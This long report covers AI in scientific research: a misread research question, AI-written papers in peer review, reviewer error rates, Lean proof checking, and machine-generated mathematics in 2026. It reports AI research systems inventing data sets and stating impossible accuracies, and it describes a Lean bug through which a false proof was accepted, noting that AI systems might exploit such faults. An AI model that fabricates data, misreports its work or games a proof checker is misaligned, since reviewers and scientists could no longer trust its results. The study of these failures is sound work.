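A laboratory test can show that an answer is wrong, but it is a slow and expensive way to discover that a system has misread the question. A September 2026 *Nature* feature by Elie Dolgin, retold by the Argentine news site Infobae, describes such a misreading. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student in biochemistry at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, wanted new ways to attack MYC, a protein that goes out of control in most cancers and that researchers have struggled for decades to stop. Clusters of other proteins help switch on the MYC gene. Dewpoint Therapeutics, a company co-founded by Richard Young, the head of Pertl's laboratory, is trying to dissolve such clusters.

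Before Co-Scientist read any papers, Pertl and her colleague Kalon Overholt spent nearly an hour correcting its interpretation of the question. It had treated the protein clusters as the drug, when they were the target. It had also assumed that clusters always activate genes, though some do the opposite. Pertl then ran the system overnight. It went through more than 700 papers, produced 108 strategies and rejected all but one, which was to glue the clusters together until the cell could no longer read the DNA. Overholt said the laboratory had never thought of anything like it.

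The tournament's pairwise comparisons would probably not have exposed the misreading, because all 108 strategies would have relied on it. Pertl and Overholt caught it because they knew what the clusters do. Here people had authority at the development stage because they could see that the question was wrong and could change it.

The scientists had much less authority over the 107 rejections. A promising strategy may have been among them, and a scientist can overturn a rejection only if she reads the rejected idea. Reading all of them might take days and use up much of the time the system had saved, but she could read ten chosen at random. If two or three of those seemed better than the top-ranked idea, she would have good reason to distrust the ranking.

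Some weeks later, Pertl repeated the request, limiting it to the time and budget of a doctoral project, and Co-Scientist returned no viable hypothesis. This shows only that the gluing idea was too expensive or slow for her to test, not that it is wrong. Anton Sinitskiy, a computational chemist at Northeastern University, said in the feature that a machine can propose anything, but testing it remains slow. Ross King, a computational biologist at Cambridge who built an early "robot scientist" that tested its own hypotheses about yeast, said that the protocols AI systems write are more like recipes and usually not very good.

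### AI-written papers in peer review

Some developers have tested their AI systems by submitting the systems' papers to human reviewers. Autoscience Institute, which builds an AI system called Carl, submitted four of Carl's papers for a machine-learning conference held in April 2025. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that the review was double-blind and that the reviewers did not know an AI system had written the papers. They accepted three of the four. People had contributed to the papers to varying degrees, so the result does not reflect Carl's work alone.

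The Japanese company Sakana AI tested its own system, the AI Scientist, more openly. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how three of the system's papers were sent to a workshop at the same conference, with the organisers' agreement. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. People chose the broad topic and picked the three papers from a larger number that the system produced, but they did not edit them. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored high enough to be accepted, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

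Sakana noted that workshops of this kind, which are smaller events attached to a conference, typically accept 60 to 70 per cent of submissions, against 20 to 30 per cent for the main conference. It judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference. At a 65 per cent acceptance rate, between two and three of every four submissions would get in on average. Even if Carl's papers faced a similar standard, three acceptances out of four would suggest only that they were about as good as the usual submission. Sakana's one out of three would suggest that its papers were weaker than that, especially since people had picked the best ones first.

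At the Agents4Science conference, organised by researchers at Stanford in October 2025, an AI system had to be the main author of each paper. AI systems also did the initial reviewing, and human experts then assessed the leading papers. The organisers accepted fewer than 50 of more than 200 papers and asked human co-authors to disclose how much the AI had done at each stage. These disclosures make the conference useful for studying how people divide work with AI systems. It is a weaker test of quality, because an AI reviewer may share an AI author's blind spots. Engelhardt raises this objection to letting a system check its own work.

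Acceptance shows that reviewers found a paper's argument and presentation good enough for that venue. Reviewers seldom rerun the experiments, so acceptance does not show that the experiments happened as described.

### What reviewers cannot see

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his colleagues tested whether two AI systems, the AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, did what they described in the papers they wrote. Undark reports that the researchers gave the systems tasks with data to which they had deliberately added noise. If 20 per cent of test examples are randomly given the wrong label, for example, even a program that knew every true label would match only 80 per cent of the recorded ones. The AI Scientist-v2 sometimes reported 95 or even 100 per cent accuracy, which was impossible given the noise in its data. Both systems seem to have sometimes invented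 a data set, analysed it, and stated in the paper that they had used the original.

Shah's team could tell that the result was impossible because they had added the noise themselves. A reviewer who received only the paper would see a clear method and an excellent score. The study, *The more you automate, the less you see*, found that the system's logs and code were far more effective for detecting such failures than the final manuscript alone. Shah proposes that journals and conferences audit both. The plots and structure files that the A-Lab's team had published helped its critics in the same way.

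Reviewers also miss errors that are visible on the page. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, sent reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, papers into which they had inserted nine major errors. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.6. Humans wrote these papers, so peer review was already missing most major errors before it was used to check papers that AI systems can write overnight.

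Experts do better when they know what to look for. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 research documents written by AI systems. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 (24 per cent) either paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it, usually without credit. Reviewers normally check whether a method is sound, and a borrowed method may well be. Searching for its source takes more work, and reviewers don't normally do it.

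These studies suggest that reviewers can catch a weak argument or a claim that contradicts what they know, but will often miss an invented data set or an idea taken from an obscure paper unless they have the records and enough time to use them.

### More hypotheses, and possibly less understanding

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

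The scientists estimated these effects themselves, and Google sells AI tools, so the seven hours are best treated as a rough estimate. A growing backlog is not necessarily bad, since a scientist with fifty ideas can choose better than one with five, but it means that a growing share of ideas is untested. Mathematicians now face a similar problem with AI-written proofs.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. A researcher may mistake the system's ability to explain a result for her own. She may think she is considering every possible hypothesis when she is considering only those her tools can test. She may also treat the tool as neutral, although its training data and designers gave it a standpoint.

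This was a hypothesis about how scientists would behave, and later evidence supports parts of it. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but that AI-assisted research covered about a 5 per cent narrower range of topics. The narrowing fits the worry about hypotheses, but the study doesn't show that anyone failed to notice it. Researchers may have gone where data were plentiful, and much of the period studied predates language models.

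There is also some evidence that people overrate themselves when they use AI. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) had people solve 20 logic problems with a chatbot's help. Participants scored about three points higher than people normally do without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Messeri and Crockett were concerned with professional scientists working in their own field, who may judge their own performance more accurately than volunteers solving logic puzzles. Overholt and Pertl, at least, quickly noticed that Co-Scientist had misread their question.

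### Whether people can learn to judge without doing the work

Overholt and Pertl knew enough about cancer biology to see the mistake. *Nature*'s feature says that judging an AI-generated idea may take more knowledge than ever, just as students get fewer chances to gain that knowledge by doing the work. Hector Zenil of King's College London expects researchers who understand the whole picture to become more valuable. Infobae's article adds that a market can pay such researchers more while dismantling the training that produces them, since scientists learn to recognise mislabelled data through years of failed experiments.

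In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether using AI impairs learning. Fifty-two programmers completed tasks with a software library they did not know, and half of them could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding out why a program fails), the skill closest to checking an AI system's work. The experiment covered about an hour of learning, so it does not show what happens over a five-year doctorate.

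One reply is that teachers can teach judgement directly. People learn to review flight plans, audit accounts and grade essays without first producing thousands of them. Engelhardt's framework for physics students, for example, asks them to predict a result and specify the checks before they let an AI system run anything. A student could also learn from a lecture the facts that Pertl and Overholt used, namely that the clusters were the target and that some of them silence genes.

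In the *BMJ* trial, a short training course in finding errors made little difference to the reviewers who took it. On the second and third papers, reviewers still found only about three of the nine major errors. Longer practice with quick feedback might work better. A supervisor could give students AI-written analyses with planted mistakes every week and then show them what they had missed. Students seldom get such prompt feedback in ordinary laboratory work.

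Some kinds of judgement take more hands-on practice than others. A student can learn from a book that some clusters silence genes, but deciding where to draw a gate on a cloud of fluorescent cells is probably harder to learn without having handled many such clouds, including some that turned out to be debris. Laboratories could therefore give up much of their routine writing and searching before they lose the ability to reject a bad result, but they should be much slower to give up their students' work with raw data.

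### AI tools that assess science

If human reviewers are short of time and miss most errors, AI systems could do the reviewing. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (2026), Carole Lee, a philosopher at the University of Washington, warns of a mistake that tends to follow and calls it "inference by false ascent". Someone designs a measure for a specific purpose, others redescribe it in more abstract terms, and people then use it for other purposes that the abstract description seems to cover. For example, the journal impact factor began as a way to help librarians decide which journals to buy. It became a measure of "scientific impact", and people then used it to judge individual articles and authors.

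Lee's main example is a set of machine-learning models that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi built to predict whether a study will replicate, meaning that a new team will get the same result. They trained the models on 96 psychology studies that other researchers had repeated, and tested them on 317 others. The models were right 65 to 78 per cent of the time. Earlier predictions, made by surveying researchers or letting them bet on the outcome, were right about half the time.

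The difficulty is in what "replicate" means. The models learned from the judgement of each replication team, and those teams mostly counted a repeat as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The project that supplied the training data had also counted successes in other ways:

| What counts as a successful replication | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| The repeat finds a significant effect in the same direction | 36% |
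| The replication team judges that it succeeded | 39% |
| The original effect lies within the repeat's margin of error | 47% |
| The two studies' data combined show a significant effect in the original direction | 68% |

An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Suppose a drug raises scores on a memory test by 4 points, where scores typically vary by 10 points between people. With 100 people in each group, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.5 per cent of the time if the drug did nothing. A second team tests 40 people in each group and again finds a 4-point difference. In a group this small, chance would produce that difference about 7 per cent of the time, which is above the usual 5 per cent limit, so the replication counts as a failure. But when the two sets of data are combined, the figure falls below 0.1 per cent, so the second study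 has made the claim more credible.

Lee argues that the models may therefore be suitable for predicting whether a repeat study will reach statistical significance, but not for deciding how much confidence a claim deserves. Yang and colleagues proposed both uses. DARPA, the US military's research agency, has sought automated confidence scores for social science findings, so the distinction could affect government decisions.

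A scientist might reasonably trust the replication alone rather than combine its data with the original study's. Lee notes that journals prefer significant results, which tends to inflate the effects in original studies. The choice depends on what the scientist wants to know and how biased she thinks the published literature is. A higher accuracy score cannot settle it, because the score is based on one definition of success.

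Lee proposes a norm she calls Critically Engaged Pragmatism, under which scientific communities keep asking what an assessment tool is for and whether it is reliable for that purpose. She draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who holds that a community earns its credibility through public criticism that its members respond to. The norm adds to computational reliabilism, because a record of reliability for one purpose may be little evidence of reliability for another. It would also apply to Co-Scientist's tournament if people began to read a high Elo rating as a probability that a hypothesis is true. But Lee accepts that scientists can scrutinise a tool only so far when it runs on a commercial model whose owner keeps its workings secret.

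Scientists could overturn Co-Scientist's and Robin's results at both the development and evaluation stages. During development, they could correct a misread question. During evaluation, they could test the suggestions in a laboratory and reanalyse the raw data. Reviewers of AI-written papers could reject an unsound argument or an inflated conclusion, but they could reliably overturn the reported experiments only if they also had the code and logs.

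## Machine-checked proofs: from the four-colour theorem to 2026

Reviewers of an AI-written paper need the code and logs because they cannot see the experiments. A mathematical proof should be easier to judge, since all the evidence is on the page and a reader can check that each step follows from earlier ones. But the proof of the four-colour theorem that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced in 1976 was too long for anyone to read.

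### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a short proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a gap. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, proved the theorem by extending Kempe's method with a computer.

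Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem by ruling out a smallest map that needs five colours, meaning one with as few countries as possible. Suppose such a map contained a country with only three neighbours. Merging that country with one of them would give a smaller map, for which four colours would be enough. When the two countries were separated again, the first could take a colour that none of its three neighbours used. The original map would then need only four colours, so a smallest five-colour map cannot contain a country with three neighbours. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand more complicated arrangements of countries and showed that a smallest five-colour map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that it could not contain any of them, which took more than a thousand hours of computing.

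In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-colour proof changes what mathematicians mean by "proof". Until then, proofs had been convincing, translatable into formal logic, and surveyable, meaning that a mathematician could check the whole argument. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof. Mathematicians believed it because they believed that the program was correct and the machine had run properly, which are beliefs about the physical world. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rests partly on something like an experiment, so some mathematical knowledge is empirical.

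Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof, so using a computer changes how mathematicians check proofs but not the concept of proof. In the same year Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that the empirical element was nothing new, since someone who does a long multiplication on paper and uses the answer also relies on not having slipped. The history of the theorem supports them. Kempe's proof was easy to survey but wrong. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt found an error, which could be repaired, in a part of Appel and Haken's proof that people had checked by hand.

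Tyler Burge, a philosopher at the University of California, Los Angeles, went further in 1998 and argued that knowledge gained through a computer proof need not be empirical. He distinguished what makes knowledge possible from what justifies it. A student who reads Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes needs good eyesight and a legible page, but neither is part of her evidence for the theorem. Burge had already held that, unless people have reason for doubt, they are entitled to accept what others intelligibly present as true without first gathering evidence that those others are reliable. He extended this entitlement to computers, which people build to serve their reasoning.

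Burge's argument does more to classify such knowledge than to help anyone decide what to believe. The entitlement lapses when there is reason for doubt, as there usually is with a new program written for a single theorem. Tymoczko was right that mathematicians then need grounds for trusting the machine. Those grounds are much better than they were in 1976, mainly because mathematicians now use proof checkers. Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem with one of them, Coq, in 2005.

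### How a proof checker works

A proof checker separates finding a proof from checking it. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013, is now the most widely used proof checker. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), the notes of a lecture at MIT, explains how it works.

Someone first writes the theorem in Lean's formal language. Lean treats every statement as a type, roughly a category of objects, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "it is raining and it is cold" is a pair, with a proof that it is raining first and a proof that it is cold second. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. So the function that swaps the halves of a pair proves "if it is raining and cold, then it is cold and raining".

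A small program called the kernel then checks that this object has the type of the stated theorem. Here it checks that the second half of the input is a proof of "cold" and the first half a proof of "raining", so the swapped pair is a proof of "cold and raining". A long proof consists of millions of such steps, and the kernel checks them all.

The kernel checks a proof object the same way whether a mathematician wrote it by hand, an automatic procedure generated it, or a language model found it after a thousand failed attempts. Freer and Subramanian compare this with cryptography, where a small trusted program checks a certificate from an untrusted party. The kernel rejects an object that does not prove the statement, however opaque or unreliable the search that produced it.

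This answers much of Tymoczko's objection. Lean's main kernel has about 8,000 lines of code, so a competent programmer can survey the checker even if nobody can survey the proof. Other programmers have written independent kernels, and the Lean developers point out that disagreements between two kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone. A computational reliabilist would count all this as evidence of reliability. It is also better evidence than biologists have for a single AlphaFold prediction, because the kernel checks the exact proof the mathematician wants to rely on.

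### What people still have to judge

The kernel establishes only that a proof object matches a formal statement. The statement may still differ from what its author meant, for example because the author left out a condition or described the wrong object. Freer and Subramanian call the chance of this "specification risk", and no kernel can remove it.

Definitions can also mislead. Mathlib, the library that most Lean users build on, had more than 127,000 of them in March 2026. It defines the slope of a curve as 0 wherever the slope does not exist. For example, the graph of the square root of x is vertical where x is 0, so it has no slope there, but Mathlib assigns it a slope of 0. The convention lets users state theorems without listing exceptions, but a reader who does not know it may conclude that the curve is flat at that point.

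Someone must also accept the axioms, the statements that Lean takes as given. Most of Lean's mathematics rests on three. One of them, the axiom of choice, implies that a solid ball can be cut into five pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Most mathematicians accept the axiom anyway because it is so useful, but that judgement is theirs, since the kernel applies whatever axioms it is given. A Lean command lists the axioms behind any theorem. The list also shows whether the proof relies on "sorry", a placeholder that lets a user leave a gap.

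People have to judge whether the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof. Checking the proof with a second kernel guards against programming mistakes, though both kernels would share any flaw in the underlying logic.

These judgements can take very little time. In the Xena Project post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London describes a 12-page AI-written paper that a colleague sent him in July 2026. It answered a question Alexander Grothendieck had posed some 60 years earlier, about whether a basic fact about finite groups also holds for group schemes, which are more general. Buzzard refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later. He did not need to follow the argument to check, in under five minutes, that the 1,076-line file stated that a counterexample existed, that the statement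 used only concepts from Mathlib, and that Lean accepted the proof.

Buzzard could move so fast because the statement relied on definitions that many people had already examined. Earlier, in May, a company had told him that its system had formalised a whole AI-generated paper on a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. A reader could miss that the formal theorem established the counterexample only if a certain deep theorem of number theory is true. A formal proof of that theorem followed a month later.

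### A flawless proof of the wrong claim

An invented example shows how badly a formal statement can miss its target. A hospital wants a proof that its infusion pump delivers every permitted dose within 60 seconds. The engineer writes T(d) for the time the pump takes to deliver a dose d. She sets the smallest permitted dose at 5 millilitres and the largest at 20, but she enters the smallest in tenths of a millilitre and the largest in millilitres. The formal theorem becomes:

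For every number d, if 50 ≤ d and d ≤ 20, then T(d) ≤ 60.

The proof takes three steps. From 50 ≤ d and d ≤ 20 it follows that 50 ≤ 20, which is false. In ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so T(d) ≤ 60. The kernel correctly accepts this proof. The theorem is true because no dose is both at least 50 and at most 20, so no dose can violate it. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. It doesn't limit how long the real pump takes, which may be an hour.

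The same hypotheses also imply that the pump never finishes within 60 seconds. The engineer could therefore have caught the slip by asking for one example of a permitted dose. Freer and Subramanian recommend proving small sanity checks of this kind. She might also have noticed that the proof never used anything about the pump. But if the two limits are inside a definition called "permitted dose", a reader who looks only at the final line will see the result the hospital wanted and miss the slip.

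A vacuous theorem does no harm in the middle of a longer proof, because using it requires proving its hypotheses, which is impossible if they contradict each other. So people need to read the final statement and the definitions it uses with great care, but can leave the thousands of intermediate statements to the kernel.

### The liquid tensor experiment

In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze, who had won the Fields Medal two years earlier, asked the Lean community to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem concerns "liquid" vector spaces, which they had introduced to apply methods from algebra to problems in analysis. According to the Lean developers, Scholze had spent much of 2019 on the proof, "almost getting crazy over it", and still had "small lingering doubts".

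Johan Commelin's team finished the check in 2022. In a project like this, the team first writes a blueprint, a document that breaks the proof into small lemmas and shows which depend on which. Lean displays the exact hypotheses and conclusion of each lemma, so a volunteer can prove one without knowing what the theorem is for. The team had to make only minor corrections to the proof, and it simplified the argument along the way. The Lean developers say that it did all this "without fully understanding the proof".

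De Prony could check the work of all his human computers, but Scholze could not be sure that his theorem was right, even though he understood it better than anyone. The team that checked it with Lean became sure without understanding it as he did. Understanding a theorem and being sure that it is right therefore do not always go together.

### Navier–Stokes and Fermat in 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI systems could write the formal proofs themselves. Two results, one new and one decades old, show how much this changed.

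The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, asks whether a fluid whose motion starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 8, 2026) proves that it can. The proof constructs a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite.

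About 10,000 AI agents working in parallel found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first ones. OpenAI's staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that the motion always stays smooth and others to disprove it, and passed useful ideas between groups. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalise and verify the proof in Lean. During the search the agents produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments), which would take a person more than 700 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Nobody has to read them, because the kernel checks only the finished proof.

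Mathematicians still have to read the theorem's statement. In OpenAI's theorem, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. The official problem allows such a force, so the theorem resolves it. But someone who heard only that the equations "blow up" might think the theorem was about a fluid with no outside force, which is a different claim.

*Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, notes that mathematicians have begun to use Lean to time-stamp theorems, claiming them before they can write them up in a form others can follow. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who was working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, held back one result because its Lean check had not finished. Buckmaster and OpenAI also disagree about who deserves credit for what, which a proof checker cannot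 settle.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, a reviewer found a gap two months later, and Wiles needed a year to close it. In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude formalised the theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. Claude agents wrote everything else, about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 450 days to read it all.

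The agents usually checked one another's statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several that were false. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. Claude also noticed that one intermediate statement was vacuous for some values of a variable, though a vacuous lemma could not have invalidated the final theorem.

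The agents' division of the work created a subtler risk of circular reasoning, because their platform checked each theorem separately and assumed that the theorems it depended on were proved. Two theorems that each relied on the other would both have passed. So the Anthropic team rebuilt the whole proof as a single project, which confirmed that it rested on the three standard axioms and had no gaps. A separate tool confirmed that the theorem matched a reference version of Fermat's statement, and a second kernel, written independently in another programming language, accepted every line.

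Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" in a comment that Anthropic published. The final statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, so anyone can judge whether it matches what Fermat meant. For Navier–Stokes, a reader has to check formal definitions of smoothness, force and energy.

### A fault in Lean

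Soon after Anthropic's announcement, a much shorter "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem passed Lean. The security firm Trail of Bits made it and explained how in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026).

Lean's kernel normally performs any calculation that a proof needs. If the calculation is long, a user can have Lean's compiler turn it into machine code and run that instead, which can be 10,000 times faster. The kernel then accepts the answer as an extra axiom without checking it. Trail of Bits found a function for extracting part of a text that gave different results in the kernel and in compiled code. For a single character at an extremely distant position in a short text, Lean's mathematical definition correctly returns nothing, but the compiled code returned the entire text.

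One can therefore prove that the piece is empty and also prove, with compiled code, that it contains the words "a truly marvelous proof". Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem, just as any claim about the pump follows from 50 ≤ 20.

The fault cast doubt on proofs that rely on compiled code, in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. It also showed that a tick from Lean does not guarantee that a proof is sound. But the fault was not in the kernel, so it did not affect proofs that rest only on the three standard axioms, including Anthropic's proof of Fermat. Anyone who asked Lean to list the axioms behind the fake proof would have seen a fourth axiom. Lean's developers merged the first repair about three hours after the report and the last one five days later.

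Trail of Bits was looking for bugs when it found the fault, during a test of an AI code-review tool. But an AI system that is only trying to get a proof accepted might exploit such a fault without anyone intending it. Freer and Subramanian had warned in March that language models will use unsound workarounds, including compiled evaluation, to get their code accepted. People who accept AI-written proofs therefore need to check the axiom list every time.

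### Checking by rerunning

Some AI results need no proof checker, because a person can repeat them. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that Claude had solved a puzzle about the elliptic curves that protect much of the internet's traffic. The US government adopted these curves as a standard in 2000. Each curve's parameters come from a "seed", a 160-bit number that the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Some people suspected that the agency had tried enormous numbers of seeds until it found a curve with a weakness only it knew about. The best story was that an employee, Jerry Solinas, had generated the seeds from a joke phrase that he later forgot.

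Claude found a different origin in under half an hour. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), it tested 34 variants of the random number generators common in the 1990s against the published seeds, and noticed a pattern of zeros that would arise by chance once in 5,810 cases. It then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock.

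In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, describes how he confirmed it with his own program. When he started the generator with the time 01:52:34 on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate was the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Luck cannot explain this, because even someone who tried all four billion or so starting values, and the first 10,000 candidates from each, would have less than one chance in 10³⁴ of hitting a given 160-bit seed.

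Valsorda could also use the answer to assess the suspicion. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. If the agency could have chosen any of them, and any of the first 16 usable candidates for each, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) seeds to choose from. The most plausible attack anyone had described needed 2⁷⁰, roughly a trillion times as many. About half of the seeds that pass the known tests never appeared in the standard, and Valsorda could not find out why.

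People had failed for 25 years to find the starting times, but a short program can check them. After running it, a cryptographer knows the answer is right and understands it completely, because it involves only a clock and a well-known generator. Lean can make a mathematician just as confident in Fermat's Last Theorem, but reading 13 million lines of Lean would not give her the same understanding.

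### Correctness without understanding

Mathematicians can thus leave the judgement of correctness to a checker if they have good reasons to trust it. They can assess those reasons themselves by reading the checker's kernel, running a second kernel and inspecting the axioms. In this respect they keep their authority even when nobody can follow the proof. A chemist relies on a thermometer in the same way, though the kernel is far more reliable and anyone can examine how it works.

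A machine can verify a proof without making it understandable to people. Claude described its own Fermat proof as "not readable as mathematics". Anthropic published the proof without comments, about 900 files are too long for Mathlib's rules, and roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. The loss of understanding is small in this case because the proof follows an argument that mathematicians have studied since the 1990s. For a new theorem there may be no such argument, and in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts at once.

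We have good reason to expect that people will often come to understand machine-checked proofs eventually. Commelin's team simplified Scholze's proof while checking it, and an AI system that can find a proof can also be asked to explain it. But an explanation works only if a person follows it, and no kernel can check that. Anthropic says that a formal proof should not replace an exposition people can read.

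Understanding also matters for judging what a theorem is worth. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out that journals consider whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean checks only correctness. It will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, though the result is of no interest. Someone has to know why the vortex in the Navier–Stokes proof speeds up, and not only that the kernel accepted the proof, before they can start to ask which other equations behave the same way or whether an engineer should care.

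People can still overturn a machine-checked result at the development stage by showing that the statement or its definitions do not express what they meant. At the inference stage, they can refuse to read more into the theorem than it states. At the evaluation stage, the kernel checks the steps, and people can overturn the result only by finding a fault in the kernel or an axiom they reject.

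## OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts: who checks and who understands

The OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem later produced more mathematics than anyone could read. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 of the model's manuscripts on GitHub. Lean can confirm a proof that nobody has read, but OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for fewer than half of the main results. Mathematicians had to read the proofs of the other results to decide whether to believe them.

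### What OpenAI released

OpenAI gave the unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and sorted the resulting manuscripts into 372 families. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, a family can include a main result along with its consequences, companion arguments or alternative proofs. If each family answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems.

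Most results came from a fixed procedure that gave one AI agent one prompt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes a line that told the model to present a full solution even if the problem was "open". According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot.

Some of the results were major. The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. It is the conjecture that all of the function's important zeros lie on a single line. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a region that gets thinner the further up one looks, but the model excluded them from a strip that never narrows. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who did this would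 win "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics.

Sources differ on how much of the work has been formally proved. Just after the release, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems, or 34 per cent. *The Day Proofs Became Cheap* (therandomarchivist, 2026) puts the share at about 42 per cent of the main results, and the Xena Project reported in November that about 45 per cent of the papers had proof code. OpenAI had promised to add formal proofs as it obtained them, which may explain the rise, though the three sources count slightly different things. The repository now holds 719 manuscripts.

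### One wrong sign, three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and spell out hypotheses.

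An invented example shows how one wrong sign can undermine three manuscripts. Suppose the first describes a shape that is useful only if two unwanted quantities cancel. The model writes 5 − 5 = 0, but it should have added the quantities to get 10, so the shape lacks the useful property. The other two manuscripts each start from this shape and try to prove something else about it. Every line in them may follow from the one before, and a referee who reads only the second manuscript will find nothing wrong with it. But neither manuscript proves its theorem, because the first did not construct the kind of shape they need.

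A Lean proof can fail this way only if its author lists the unproved fact as a hypothesis, where a reader can see it. Otherwise the second theorem must use a formal proof about the shape, and Lean's kernel would reject the sum. Mowshowitz notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a group without Lean proofs.

Leslie Ann Goldberg, head of computer science at Oxford, had warned in June that wrong results would spread as people built on them. The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use* (2026) quotes her as saying that inaccurate AI-written drafts are easy to produce and could clutter the literature. In October one company controlled all three manuscripts and could withdraw them together. If strangers in other countries had written the two dependent papers, they might not have heard about the sign error for months.

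### Reading thirty manuscripts

In July, Kevin Buzzard accepted an AI-written counterexample in under five minutes because it came with a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that in October he looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. He expected the community to take time to accept the results.

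The time needed depends on how many people can check each manuscript. If a specialist needs two weeks for each of the six or seven relevant manuscripts without a Lean proof, Buzzard's share would take him about three months. Many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and according to the Hindustan Times article that counted the Lean proofs, mathematicians will probably need years to work out what the model has found and how. Only a handful of mathematicians may know a given area of number theory well enough to referee a paper in it, so the total number of mathematicians in the world matters less than it seems.

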